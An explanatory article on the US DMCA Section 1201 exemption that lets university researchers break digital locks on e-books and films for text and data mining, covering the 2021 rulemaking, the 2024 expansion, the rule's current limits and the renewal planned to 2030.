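# The Samuelson Clinic and the DMCA text and data mining exemption for researchers

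## Why did researchers need permission to break digital locks?

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large collections of works to find patterns and other information in them. It needs a corpus, a set of digital copies of the works. In the United States, most e-books and most films on disc carry a technological protection measure (TPM), a digital lock such as encryption that controls access to the work. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumvention (bypassing or removing a TPM without the copyright owner's authority). In October 2021 the Librarian of Congress adopted a temporary exemption for academic researchers. Three organisations of authors, professors and libraries had requested it, represented by the Samuelson Clinic at Berkeley Law. The Librarian renewed and widened the exemption in 2024, and in October 2026 the US Copyright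 Office said it intends to recommend renewing it again, to 2030.

David Bamman, who uses computers to study literature and film at the University of California, Berkeley, described the problem in a November 2020 letter. The petitioners filed it with the Copyright Office alongside one from the Association for Computers and the Humanities (2020) and fourteen others. In 2018 Bamman had set out to measure directorial style, meaning the patterns in shot length, colour and the mix of close-ups and long shots that let a viewer recognise a Wes Anderson film at once. He wanted about 10,000 films. Software that copies a DVD directly would have been fast and accurate, but it would have broken the disc's encryption. So he bought the DVDs, played them on a computer and recorded the screen, which took two hours for a two-hour film. After roughly 200 films he worked out that the full set would take one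 person ten years of full-time work, and he gave up.

### The prohibition and the penalty

Congress wrote Section 1201 because digital files are easy to copy perfectly and in bulk, which helps pirates as much as it helps publishers. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) sets out, the law defines circumvention broadly to include descrambling, decrypting and any other way of bypassing a technological protection measure (TPM) without the owner's authority. Bypassing a TPM still counts as circumvention even if a researcher has bought the e-book and has a lawful purpose.

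US copyright law is fairly generous to research because fair use permits some copying without permission. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. But fair use is a defence to copyright infringement. Breaking a digital lock is a separate wrong under Section 1201 of the DMCA, with its own remedies and no general fair use exception. Rachael Samberg and Timothy Vollmer, who advise researchers at Berkeley's library, illustrated the result by comparing two groups of scholars who run the same analysis to answer the same question. Scholars whose texts have no digital locks can rely on fair use, while those who have to break a lock violate the law before the analysis starts.

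The statute contains some permanent exemptions, including one for nonprofit libraries and educational institutions, but that exemption does not help with text and data mining. Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, an institution may circumvent only to decide whether to acquire a work, and may not use the copy for anything else.

The argument that the mining itself is fair use rests mainly on two decisions by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

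In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), authors and their associations sued over a database of scanned books that a group of libraries had pooled. Users could search the full text, but the results showed only page numbers and the number of hits on each page. The court held that this was fair use because a search index has a different purpose from a book (lawyers call this "transformative"), the index does not replace the book, and the libraries guarded the scans closely.

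*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) went further because Google showed users some of the text, up to three snippets of a book per search, each no longer than an eighth of a page. Google also let users chart how often a word appeared in published books over time, a simple form of TDM. The court again found fair use, reasoning that the public learned about the books without receiving a substantial substitute for them. It added that the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

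The books in both cases had no TPMs, so neither court had to address circumvention. The scope of the two rulings became a central dispute in the 2021 proceeding and has since come up again in lawsuits over AI training.

A separate provision, 17 U.S.C. 1203, sets the penalties. A copyright owner may claim either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a researcher unlocked 5,000 e-books and a court counted one act for each, statutory damages would total between $1 million and $12.5 million. Those totals assume that the owners of all 5,000 books sue, but none of them would need to prove a lost sale.

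A court must waive the damages if a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was violating the law. For anyone else who proves the same, the court can choose whether to reduce or waive them. This offers little protection to a scholar who has already asked a campus copyright adviser whether the plan is legal, and Samberg and Vollmer routinely received such questions.

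### Working around the locks

Researchers had other ways to build a corpus, and the 2020 letters are most useful for their figures on what each one cost. The letter writers all wanted the exemption, and some of their evidence is weak. For example, the Association for Computers and the Humanities reported that 100% of the members who answered its survey would find circumvention useful, but did not say how many had answered. The accounts of particular projects are stronger evidence.

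Instead of using e-books, researchers can scan printed copies and convert the page images to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. Bamman's group did this with 500 books and spent most of four months scanning them. At Temple University, according to Alex Wermer-Colan, several library departments and half a dozen staff and student workers took three years to digitize about 500 books. At these rates, a corpus of 5,000 books would take Bamman's group about three years and Temple about thirty.

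Estimates of how long it takes to digitise a printed book vary widely. Figures from the Data-Sitters Club, a group of scholars who analyse the *Baby-Sitters Club* children's novels, add up to between 35 and 70 minutes for a 130-page volume. Melanie Walsh, then at Cornell, estimated two to ten hours for a book, and James Clawson of Grambling State University estimated dozens of hours for a novel. The differences are probably due partly to the books' length and partly to how clean a text each of them needed. The Data-Sitters estimated that converting an e-book takes less than five minutes and adds no errors. The group had been buying used paper copies for a couple of dollars each, and said it would happily have bought the e-books from the publisher instead.

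Bamman measured a word error rate of 0.305% in his scans, or roughly one wrong word per page. That rate is tolerable for some questions, but OCR errors are not random. Ted Underwood, who studies literary change over centuries at the University of Illinois, pointed out that different typefaces and printing methods produce different kinds of error, so an apparent trend in the novel might really be a trend in printing. He had a federal grant of $73,122 to study the distortion. To measure it, he needed clean texts to compare with the scans, but he had few clean texts of books still under copyright. OCR is less accurate in other languages. Hoyt Long, who works on Japanese literature at the University of Chicago, reported accuracy of 90 to 95% for more contemporary books and much less for older ones.

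HathiTrust was the best of the existing collections, with 17.4 million works in 2020. Scholars at member institutions could analyse its in-copyright books inside a "data capsule", a sealed virtual computer from which they could export only derived data. Underwood had to refine his code outside the capsule and test it inside, sometimes switching between the two as many as a hundred times for one project. Each switch took about five minutes, so a hundred meant more than eight hours of waiting. Dan Sinykin of Emory University, who was writing a book on how corporate mergers changed American fiction, had to drop some very long novels because his capsule lacked the computing power to process them.

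The collection also reflects what university libraries buy, so it has few romance, science fiction and young adult novels. Walsh found that it lacked both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The U.S. Copyright Office recorded an average annual membership fee of $7,146 for the libraries with the smallest budgets, and more than $14,000 for larger ones. Clawson, whose university is historically Black, noted that few such institutions were members. Underwood still expected to use HathiTrust for the largest studies, but wanted to fill its gaps with books he had bought.

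Commercial databases also limit researchers' control over their work. Long and Andrew Piper of McGill University both complained that many of them allow only the vendor's own algorithms. Researchers cannot check the method behind a surprising result or add books to correct a bias in the collection. Publishers pointed to a growing market in TDM licences, but their example covered journal articles. The petitioners replied that nobody had shown that licences existed for popular fiction or films.

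That left works out of copyright, which in 2020 broadly meant those published before 1925. Many scholars moved their research to these works. One member told the Association for Computers and the Humanities that they had built their entire career around the public domain to avoid dealing with copyright. But some subjects can't be studied using works that old. Jes Lopez, a doctoral student at Michigan State University, was studying novels with characters whom the author identifies as autistic or as having Asperger's syndrome. Asperger's entered the American diagnostic manual in 1994, so every book she needed was in copyright.

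Film scholars had no equivalent of HathiTrust. Most could lawfully copy films only by screen capture, which took years, lowered the resolution and lost the chapter boundaries. These drawbacks mattered to researchers like Eric Hoyt of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who wanted to track colour, brightness and contrast across decades of film and television.

Some people broke the locks anyway. Walsh recalled reading articles in graduate school that did not give the source of their texts, and later learning in private conversations that the scholars had probably broken the locks on e-books. Nobody could replicate such work properly. Samberg and Vollmer noted that the law also gave scholars a strange incentive to use files that someone else had unlawfully unlocked. Section 1201 penalises the person who breaks the lock, so a scholar who mines the unlocked files does not violate it.

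### How an exemption comes about

In 1998 the House Commerce Committee worried that a flat ban on circumvention would undermine fair use, so Congress added what the committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism, now known as the triennial rulemaking. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of works from the ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

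Anyone may start the process by filing a petition, a short form explaining the exemption they want, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). The Office sorts the petitions into classes and publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. In October 2020 it made text and data mining Class 7, with films as 7(a) and literary works as 7(b). Three rounds of written comments follow, in which supporters present their full case and evidence, opponents answer, and supporters reply.

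The Office then holds public hearings, as it did over Zoom in April 2021. Afterward, it may send participants written questions and meet them informally. The Register must also consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). She then sends her recommendation to the Librarian, who adopts the final rule. An exemption lasts three years. Since the 2018 cycle, petitioners have been able to seek renewal through a shorter process, in which they declare that nothing material has changed and the Office checks for meaningful opposition.

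The burden of proof falls on those who want the exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the record must show that it is more likely than not that the ban will harm people's ability to make noninfringing uses of a class of works over the next three years. The use has to be likely to be lawful, and doubtful cases do not get the benefit of the doubt. The ban itself has to be the cause of the harm. "Mere inconveniences" are not enough, which is why the professors' letters dwell on hours per book and words per page. In judging the harm, the Register weighs five statutory factors:

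1. the availability for use of copyrighted works;
2. the availability of works for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes;
3. the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research;
4. the effect of circumvention on the market for, or value of, copyrighted works;
5. any other factors the Librarian considers appropriate.

Section 1201 also bans trafficking in circumvention tools, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban through the rulemaking. A researcher may therefore be allowed to break a lock while it remains illegal for anyone to sell her the tools to do it.

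### The clinic and its clients

Building a record like this takes months of legal work, and few literature departments have lawyers. At the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic, Berkeley law students represent clients under faculty supervision. Its associate director, Erik Stallman, works with the students to help researchers because, according to his profile on The Data-Sitters Club website, copyright law sometimes solves one group's problem by creating one for another group.

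Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide readership, asked that researchers be allowed to break digital locks on books. Scholars who mine texts are authors too, and the group's *Hearing on New 1201 Exemption to Enable Text and Data Mining Research* (2021) reports the clinic's argument that the ban on breaking locks was keeping them from producing new works of their own. Part of the group's later *TDM and Copyright Report* (2024) covers where scholars get material for a corpus and the difficulties with each source.

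The American Association of University Professors, which represents faculty across disciplines, said it signed the 2020 comment because the ban on breaking digital locks leaves academics "adversely affected" in their ability to make fair use of films and books. The quoted phrase comes from the statutory test.

The third petitioner, the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA), represents major American library associations on copyright policy. Their members buy many of the books and discs that researchers want to study, and at universities such as Temple they had also been doing the scanning.

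## How did the clinic win the exemption in 2021 and its expansion in 2024?

In September 2020 the clinic's clients petitioned for a broader exemption than they eventually got. They wanted researchers to be able to bypass the locks on electronic literary works and films for text and data mining (Authors Alliance, 2020). Their proposal contained no security requirements, and in their full comment in December they said the exemption would apply to both commercial and non-commercial uses. They narrowed the request in a reply in March 2021, at a hearing in April and in talks with the Copyright Office that summer. The Register of Copyrights then narrowed it further. Most of the conditions in the 2021 rule responded to specific objections.

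Two trade groups, the Association of American Publishers (AAP) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), opposed the exemption for books. Joint Creators, a coalition of entertainment industry associations, opposed the exemption for films. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) and AACS LA, which license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs respectively, also opposed it in a joint filing. The opponents complained that the proposal was too broad and that profit-seeking companies could take advantage of it.

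In their March reply, the petitioners limited the exemption to scholarly research and teaching by people affiliated with a nonprofit library, archive, museum or institution of higher education, and added a duty to use "reasonable security measures". At the hearing on 7 April, Erik Stallman of the clinic went further and accepted that research and teaching should be the only permitted purposes. He also told the Office that scholars would assemble their own corpora to answer their own questions and would not ask to use other people's. The petitioners changed their position on that point three years later.

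### The research behind the request

The written record already included David Bamman's abandoned study of directorial style. At the hearing he described a different kind of project to the Office, a study of how films represent violence. The researcher collects digital copies of the films and runs an algorithm over each entire film to reduce the relevant information to a numerical score. For violence, that information includes the dialogue in the subtitles and the amounts of red, green and blue in the images. Bamman said the work needed "high precision fidelity". The disc's encryption prevented him from copying the original image data, and a screen recording is a poor substitute because any loss of picture quality affects the measurements.

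The opponents had suggested screen capture as the alternative for films. The Register rejected it, citing Bamman's testimony and a finding from the 2012 rulemaking that screen capture produces lower-quality images.

The need for an exemption was less clear for books, since scholars could use HathiTrust or scan printed copies. AAP dismissed the drawbacks of these alternatives as "mere inconveniences", but the professors' letters had described them in detail. Temple's library, for example, reported that HathiTrust lacked the vast majority of its science fiction collection, and one early-career scholar had no research funds or student workers for scanning. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that these difficulties may effectively prevent some research.

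The letters also helped define the use the Register was asked to approve. When she set out that use, she described Dan Sinykin's study of publishing mergers, which required fiction from the 1950s to 2020, and Eric Hoyt's study of film and television style. Both scholars wanted to draw conclusions about a large body of work and could do so without giving the public a copy of anything in it.

### Whether mining is fair use

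The petitioners argued that the *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* decisions had settled the fair use question. AAP replied that the law was "far from settled" because fair use depends on the facts of each case, and the court had approved two particular services, each with its own display limits and security.

Joint Creators also cited a later decision by the same court, *Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes let its customers search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court thought the service was at least somewhat transformative but ruled that it was not fair use. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Register consults, did not find the comparison persuasive. TVEyes' customers could watch almost everything Fox broadcast, whereas only researchers and the people checking their work would have access to a corpus.

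The Register agreed with the opponents that no court had declared all copying for text and data mining to be fair use, but she took some guidance from the cases. Courts had found copying to build a search function transformative in at least some circumstances. They had also looked closely at how much of a work the public could see and how well the copies were protected.

She then went through the four fair use factors. On the first, the purpose of the use, she found that the research was non-commercial and likely to be transformative, because calculating statistics about novels serves a different purpose from the novels themselves. She compared this with Google's charts of word frequency. She also cited *A.V. v. iParadigms*, a 2009 appeals court decision about a company that stored students' papers to detect plagiarism. The company kept the papers whole and unaltered, but its purpose was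 unrelated to what the students had written.

The nature of the works counted against the petitioners, since novels and films are creative and copyright protects creative work most strongly, but the Register gave this little weight. Copying entire works was likely to be reasonable because the researchers needed data about the entire work.

### Reading what is in the corpus

Late in the case, the petitioners changed their position on whether researchers needed to view the works in a corpus. In March they had said that scholars did not need the exemption to read books or watch films they had already obtained lawfully. Stallman testified in April that researchers would not be able to view the full text through the corpus. But in reply to the Office's written questions after the hearing, Authors Alliance and the Library Copyright Alliance said that a complete ban on viewing would "comprehensively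 undermine" the research. A scholar with a surprising result has to look at the passage or scene behind it to find out whether the method worked.

The petitioners pointed to HathiTrust's policy, which allows researchers to consult specific passages for this purpose. The Register noted that they had introduced the policy too late. The opponents had no real opportunity to answer the new position, although their earlier filings had objected to it. They had argued that a researcher who can open every work in the corpus may just be moving her books and films into a more convenient format, which the Office has consistently refused to treat as fair use. If she then reads a novel for the story, her purpose is no longer different from the author's.

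The Register allowed researchers to view the text, but solely to verify research findings. The HathiTrust policy that the petitioners had cited was broader. It also lets researchers consult the text while they develop and revise their algorithms, and select short quotations for publication. The 2021 wording left it unclear whether a scholar whose code failed halfway through a project, before she had findings to verify, could open a book to see what had gone wrong.

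### Licences and lost sales

The opponents argued that unlocked copies would replace sales and that free mining would undercut the market for mining licences.

The petitioners argued that the exemption would not hurt sales, because a computational analysis of a film is no substitute for watching it. Universities would already own the works, and files prepared for machine processing are hard for people to read. The Register accepted that the copies would not replace the originals, provided that researchers did not read or view them in the ordinary way.

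AAP called the licensing market "nascent, but growing". The petitioners pointed to the lack of evidence of licences for popular fiction or films. They also argued that if a potential market were enough to defeat fair use, owners could block research just by never offering a licence. The Register did not need to decide how quickly the market was growing, because she relied on the ruling in *HathiTrust* that lost licence fees count only when the new use substitutes for the original. That is a strong answer for researchers because it holds even if licences become widely available, but it depends on other courts following the Second Circuit.

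The disc-encryption bodies argued that copyright owners had priced discs on the understanding that buyers could only play them, and would have charged more had they expected text and data mining. AAP warned that publishers might withhold electronic editions to avoid piracy. The Register thought owners were unlikely to withdraw electronic versions entirely because of such a narrow scholarly use.

Even so, she did not find that the petitioners had shown that the market factor favoured them. A corpus might contain thousands of unlocked works, and a leak could damage sales whatever the researcher intended. Her conclusion that the mining was likely to be fair therefore depended on keeping the copies secure.

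### How the security condition came about

The petitioners preferred the phrase "reasonable security measures" because other exemptions already used it, and because a small corpus does not need as much protection as a collection the size of HathiTrust. Matthew Sag, a law professor who filed in support, also favoured a flexible standard. AAP objected that individual researchers could not judge what protection was necessary, so their institutions should be responsible.

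There was little evidence about what adequate protection would involve. On 16 April 2021, nine days after the hearing, the Office wrote to the participants and asked them for minimum measures that would be sufficient. Their answers of 21 May were far apart:

| Participant | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Joint Creators | Copyright owners should have time to write guidelines, and institutions should have to follow them |
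| DVD CCA and AACS LA | Strong encryption, a separate server, limited network access, and deletion when the project ends |
| AAP and SIIA | A federal standard for highly sensitive material; AAP also wanted controls on downloading and deletion of the corpus |
| Authors Alliance and LCA | A plan tailored to the institution's systems and to the corpus |

The standard AAP and SIIA had in mind came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote it to protect sensitive but unclassified government information held outside federal systems. The disc-encryption bodies and Joint Creators drew on the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which lets rightsholders take measures to protect the networks and databases where their works are stored.

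By August the petitioners were discussing these proposals with the Office. A letter of 9 August records their concern that some were unworkable, especially a physically separate server. They offered to require researchers to consult their university's IT office while assembling a corpus, and agreed to specify that security had to prevent downloading, dissemination and unauthorised access. The NTIA supported a flexible framework that took account of the type of work, the institution's resources and changing threats.

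The Register found "reasonable" too subjective but did not have enough evidence to write a technical standard herself, so she let copyright owners and universities agree on measures. Until they did, a university had to protect the corpus in the same way as its own highly confidential information, such as medical records, payroll systems and government identification numbers. The rule did not specifically require encryption, a separate server or deletion.

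This fallback had two sources. In *Google Books*, the court was satisfied that Google kept the scans off the internet and protected them with the measures it used for its own confidential information. At the April hearing, Hoffman, a witness from the University of California, Berkeley, testified that the university would treat such a corpus as "highly sensitive". Researchers would sign an agreement and register the project with the information security office, staff would receive training, and the university would monitor its systems for intrusions.

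The arrangement benefits from the strong reason universities already have to protect their payroll and medical data, but copyright owners cannot easily see which measures a given university uses. The Register therefore required a university using the fallback to describe its measures when an owner whose work was in the corpus made a reasonable request. Owners who considered the measures inadequate could object in a later rulemaking. She also said there was "some cause for optimism" that the two sides would agree on a common set of measures.

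### What the petitioners did not get

The Register limited the exemption to researchers at nonprofit institutions of higher education, along with students and IT staff working at their direction. She left out independent libraries, archives and museums because all the proposed projects came from colleges and universities, and there was no evidence that the other institutions could secure a large corpus. The Library Copyright Alliance's case therefore produced no exemption for libraries outside higher education.

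The petitioners had asked for access to works that researchers had "lawfully obtained". The Register required the institution to own each copy or hold a licence with no time limit, which ruled out rented and borrowed copies. For films, the petitioners had asked her to cover all digital transmissions, but she covered only discs and digital downloads. She included the word "solely", which Stallman had accepted in April, but not the express ban on commercial use that the NTIA had suggested.

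The Librarian adopted the recommendation, and the exemption took effect on 28 October under the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). Authors Alliance welcomed the result in *Librarian of Congress Grants 1201 Exemption to Enable Text Data Mining Research* but acknowledged "some important limitations".

### The dispute over sharing in 2024

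One of those limitations was that the 2021 rule let researchers at other universities use a corpus only to collaborate with the people who had built it or to replicate their research. If one university had bought and unlocked 5,000 novels to study dialogue, a scholar elsewhere who wanted to study the same novels' settings could not use that corpus. Her university would have to acquire and unlock the 5,000 novels itself.

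Renewing the exemption was much easier than winning it. The petitioners applied in July 2023, and Authors Alliance (2023) reported on 19 October that the Office had recommended renewing both parts. Nobody opposed renewal for literary works, and renewal for films drew one opposing comment. The petitioners also asked the Office to expand the exemption so that researchers at other universities could use an existing corpus for independent work. AAP opposed the expansion.

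AAP first argued, correctly, that the petitioners had proposed the restriction themselves. Their March 2021 reply had allowed outside access only for collaboration and for replicating and verifying findings, and Stallman's testimony about scholars building their own corpora was consistent with it. The Register had repeated both points in describing the use she was assessing. But her fair use reasoning depended little on the restriction. Counting words in a novel has the same purpose whether or not the person counting them unlocked the book. HathiTrust, the petitioners' main precedent, already allowed scholars from many institutions to run their own projects on one shared collection.

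AAP also argued that sharing was risky. More users do mean more accounts that someone could misuse or steal. But when a second university builds its own corpus, there are two complete sets of unlocked books to protect. The risk of sharing therefore depends largely on whether outside researchers analyse the corpus where it is already stored or their university receives a copy, which creates another place from which the books could leak.

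AAP's remaining point was that the Mellon Foundation, a large American funder of the arts and humanities, had paid for the projects that demonstrated how researchers used the exemption. This is a fair reason for caution about demand, since a grant can support work that few departments would pay for themselves. It is less relevant to the legal question, because academic research often relies on grants, and the source of the money does not make a corpus more likely to leak or the mining less likely to be fair use.

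In October 2024 the petitioners won the main change they wanted. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), researchers at other nonprofit institutions of higher education could now access a corpus for independent research. The Copyright Office also modified the provisions on security and on viewing the works, but refused a separate request for an exemption covering AI security research. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explained that the rest of the exemption stayed largely the same, so universities still had to obtain their copies lawfully and keep them secure.

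## What does the rule allow now, and who can use it?

The exemption consists of two nearly identical paragraphs of federal regulations, 37 C.F.R. 201.40(b)(4) for motion pictures and 201.40(b)(5) for literary works. The current text, in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 28 October 2024, and a project has to meet every condition in it.

### Which works and which copies

For films, the rule covers DVDs and Blu-ray discs with the standard encryption, and films that owners offer for digital download. It does not cover streaming. That gap is growing because some productions are released only on streaming services. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024), an interview study for Authors Alliance, reported film scholars' complaints that streaming services had also withdrawn titles altogether.

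For text, the rule covers literary works distributed electronically, in practice mostly e-books. It excludes computer programs and compilations made specifically for TDM. Database vendors sell these compilations to libraries as add-ons to ordinary subscriptions, typically for $18,000 to $30,000 per vendor per year, according to the librarians and scholars in Howard-Sukhil's study. The rule doesn't let a university that can't afford the add-on buy one month of it and unlock the files.

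As in 2021, the university must own each lawfully acquired copy or hold a licence with no time limit on access. This excludes subscriptions that lapse when the library stops paying. It also excludes copies that belong to the researcher rather than the university, such as 300 DVDs that a professor buys with her own money and keeps at home.

### Who may break the lock

The exemption still covers only researchers affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, and students and IT staff working at their direction. They may bypass access controls only to mine a corpus for scholarly research and teaching.

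The institution must be accredited, legally authorised to teach beyond secondary school, and public or nonprofit. It must also award bachelor's degrees or offer at least two years of study that count towards one, so many community colleges qualify. For-profit universities, companies, newspapers and independent research institutes do not.

Like companies, scholars without a university post cannot use the exemption. Howard-Sukhil suspected that the restrictions would make it hard even to find independent scholars doing this kind of work in the United States, and the study did not include any.

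The rule does not define "affiliated", so it is unclear whether some people qualify. A doctoral student with her own project might count as an affiliated researcher, or she might need a professor to direct her. Librarians often support TDM projects, but the rule does not name them, so a librarian who unlocks the files would have to qualify as a researcher or as IT staff.

### What changed in October 2024

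The Librarian left those conditions alone and rewrote four others:

| Provision | 2021 rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the works | Only to verify research findings | Only to conduct TDM research or teaching |
| Access for researchers at other universities | Only to collaborate or to replicate research | For any TDM research or teaching |
| Security standard | Measures agreed with copyright owners or, if there were none, the university's own measures for highly confidential information | Measures agreed with all interested copyright owners, or the university's own measures for highly confidential information |
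| Who may ask about security | An owner whose work is in the corpus | An owner who reasonably believes that their work is in the corpus, or a trade association |

The new viewing provision lets a scholar whose code fails halfway through a project open the books to find out why. The Register explained that viewing must further the research, for example by preparing or annotating works for analysis, and that nobody may view a work for its expressive value.

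Annotation matters because much of the labour goes into it. Assistants may have to mark every chapter break, sentence boundary and obsolete spelling before a program can use the text. One scholar told Howard-Sukhil that a trained team of two or three students, each working five to ten hours a week, needed two months to mark up a single volume. The team therefore spent about 80 to 260 hours looking at the text.

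The same limit applies to teaching. A class may run an analysis on the corpus and look at the scenes behind a result, but an instructor who only wants to show clips must rely on a separate exemption for short portions of films.

#### Access from other universities

An outside researcher's university does not need to own any of the works in the corpus, but "access" here means only that the host university may give her credentials to work with the corpus on its servers over a secure connection. The host may not send her a copy or let her download any of the works, even if her own university has bought all the same books.

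She therefore depends on the host's willingness to give her access, and the interviews suggest that this will often be a problem. One librarian said it was "all but impossible" to get a university login for someone from outside. Collaborators had ended up keeping shared corpora on Google Drive or Dropbox, which makes it hard to comply with the security condition. At universities with the strictest systems, outside collaborators could not get access at all. These interviews took place under the 2021 rule, but the 2024 changes did not make university login systems more flexible.

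#### Security

The university must use effective measures to prevent anyone from downloading or disseminating the works. As of October 2024, copyright owners and universities had no known agreement on what those measures should be, so universities were relying on their own.

The result varies widely among institutions. At a small college, the most sensitive records may be students' names, addresses and ID numbers, and staff may have fairly easy access to them. A university with a hospital or government contracts may put a collection of DVDs under the same protection as medical records. Researchers in such systems told Howard-Sukhil that approval could take up to a semester, that they could not install the software they wanted, and that they had less computing power than usual. The protection is stricter there because of the other data the university stores, not because the films are more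 valuable to a pirate.

Several scholars also believed, wrongly, that they had to destroy the corpus at the end of a project.

#### Answering copyright owners

If a copyright owner makes a reasonable request, the university must provide information about "the nature of" its security measures. The rule does not require it to hand over a list of the works in the corpus.

This provision had already led to a dispute while the petitioners were seeking the 2024 expansion. AAP wrote to researchers who had taken part in the rulemaking and demanded, within two weeks, details of their security, including staff training, contracts and intrusion alarms. Authors Alliance thought the researchers had no duty to answer, because AAP had not identified any of its members' books in a corpus.

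That defence is weaker now because a reasonable belief is enough, and any large publisher could reasonably believe that a corpus of 5,000 recent novels contains some of its own. A university must also answer even if it uses an agreed standard, whereas the 2021 duty applied only to a university using its own. Oddly, the regulation refers to a trade association "representing such author", although AAP represents publishers. Howard-Sukhil suggested asking the Copyright Office to clarify this, but the Register's explanation refers simply to trade associations, so a university would be unwise to refuse a request because it came from a publishers' association.

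### Limits outside the rule

The exemption removes liability only for breaking the digital lock. A copyright owner can still sue for infringement and argue that the copying was not fair use.

The exemption also does not lift the separate ban on trafficking in circumvention tools, which has two parts, as the Library of Congress explained in 2021. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools for defeating controls on access, and Section 1201(b) covers tools for defeating measures that protect the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as a block on copying.

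Both parts of the ban cover services, so a university may be unable to hire a company to decrypt its DVDs. A researcher also takes a risk if she posts her unlocking script for colleagues at other universities. Because the ban covers making tools, her legal position is not entirely clear even if she keeps the script to herself.

For people who study books, contracts are the bigger obstacle. The terms of the Amazon Kindle, Apple and Barnes & Noble stores all forbid customers to break the locks, and the exemption is no defence to a claim for breach of contract. Authors Alliance estimated in 2023 that Kindle had about 81% of the market for popular consumer e-books. Howard-Sukhil found only one major vendor whose terms arguably allow academics to break the locks, and it did not stock many of the titles that scholars needed. Most consumer vendors do not offer universities a separate licence either.

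One scholar called the exemption "dead in the water because of Amazon's Terms of Service". Discs are easier to use because a university that buys a DVD does not normally agree to such terms.

Libraries do negotiate licences for journals, newspapers and other databases, with more mixed results. Many have obtained clauses that protect fair use, and many publishers allow mining of anything a researcher can lawfully read. But librarians told Howard-Sukhil that vendors increasingly insist on banning TDM, or the automated downloading it requires, unless the library buys the add-on. Some vendors cap downloads at 200 articles a day. If a researcher exceeds the cap, the entire campus can lose access, so librarians have a strong reason to enforce terms they dislike.

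Researchers who breach a database licence may also have to retract published work. In July 2021 four researchers retracted an article on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy from the journal *PLOS ONE* because they had mined news articles in a way that the University of Ottawa's database licence did not permit. Ottawa is in Canada, but the same could happen under an American university's licence.

Most scholars believe that private parties can sign away the protection of fair use and the TDM exemption by agreeing to such terms, according to Howard-Sukhil, though the study describes the law as not entirely clear. Few researchers want to find out in court. One told the interviewers that wanting to avoid becoming "the test case in a court battle" had constrained their whole research programme.

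### How much researchers use it

Nobody appears to have published a count of the projects that rely on the exemption. The rule does not require universities to register or report them, so there is no official figure.

The most detailed evidence is Howard-Sukhil's study, for which Authors Alliance interviewed about 40 scholars and library staff between September and November 2023. The interviewees, quoted anonymously, ranged from graduate students to tenured professors and from small liberal arts colleges to large research universities, and worked in the humanities, social sciences and computing. The study is good evidence of the kinds of difficulty people meet, but the interviewees were not a random sample, and the study does not report how many had used the exemption. Authors Alliance was also asking the Office for a broader rule at the time, so it had an interest in showing the existing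 rule's flaws.

Even so, film and text scholars had very different experiences with the exemption. The film scholars were all grateful for it, since they previously had no authorised way to get the files. Their complaints were mostly practical, such as storage that cost one of them about $500 a month for 12 terabytes. Almost all the scholars who worked on books complained about contract terms, and many had not used the exemption at all.

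The exemption can save researchers a great deal of time when they can use e-books. One scholar took about a thousand hours to buy tens of thousands of e-books, break their digital locks and remove everything but the literary text. That is at most three minutes a book, far less than scanning takes.

One librarian estimated that 90% of the scholars who came to them with a TDM idea gave it up because of the work of building a dataset and uncertainty about copyright. The estimate doesn't separate these two causes, and a better rule could fix only the uncertainty. Some colleges also have nobody who can explain the rule, and several interviewees wrongly thought that it did not cover teaching.

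The need for it has probably grown since the interviews. HathiTrust announced in October 2024 that its research center, which ran the data capsules, planned to end its services in 2026.

More recent evidence comes from Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, dated 24 August 2026. The petition lists researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Chicago and Dartmouth among those using the exemption or seeking guidance. Researchers at smaller institutions, including Haverford College and Hofstra University, had expressed interest. Authors Alliance had reached "well over a thousand" researchers, librarians and other faculty through workshops, consultations and conference talks, though many of them may never have unlocked a book.

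The petition also cites the abstracts of a 2025 digital humanities conference, which show that the field is active but not how much of its work depends on breaking digital locks. Renewal requires little more than this. David Hansen, the executive director of Authors Alliance, had to make the usual statement that nothing material had changed and declare under penalty of perjury that researchers were likely to rely on the exemption.

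### Renewal to 2030

The Samuelson Clinic represented Authors Alliance on that petition, which covers literary works. The Library Copyright Alliance joined the petition through its own counsel. The American Association of University Professors, a petitioner in 2021 and 2024, is not named on it. Films require a separate renewal petition.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it had reviewed all 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew meaningful opposition and now has to go through the full process, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Both halves of the TDM exemption are therefore on course for renewal from October 2027 to October 2030, with the current text unchanged.

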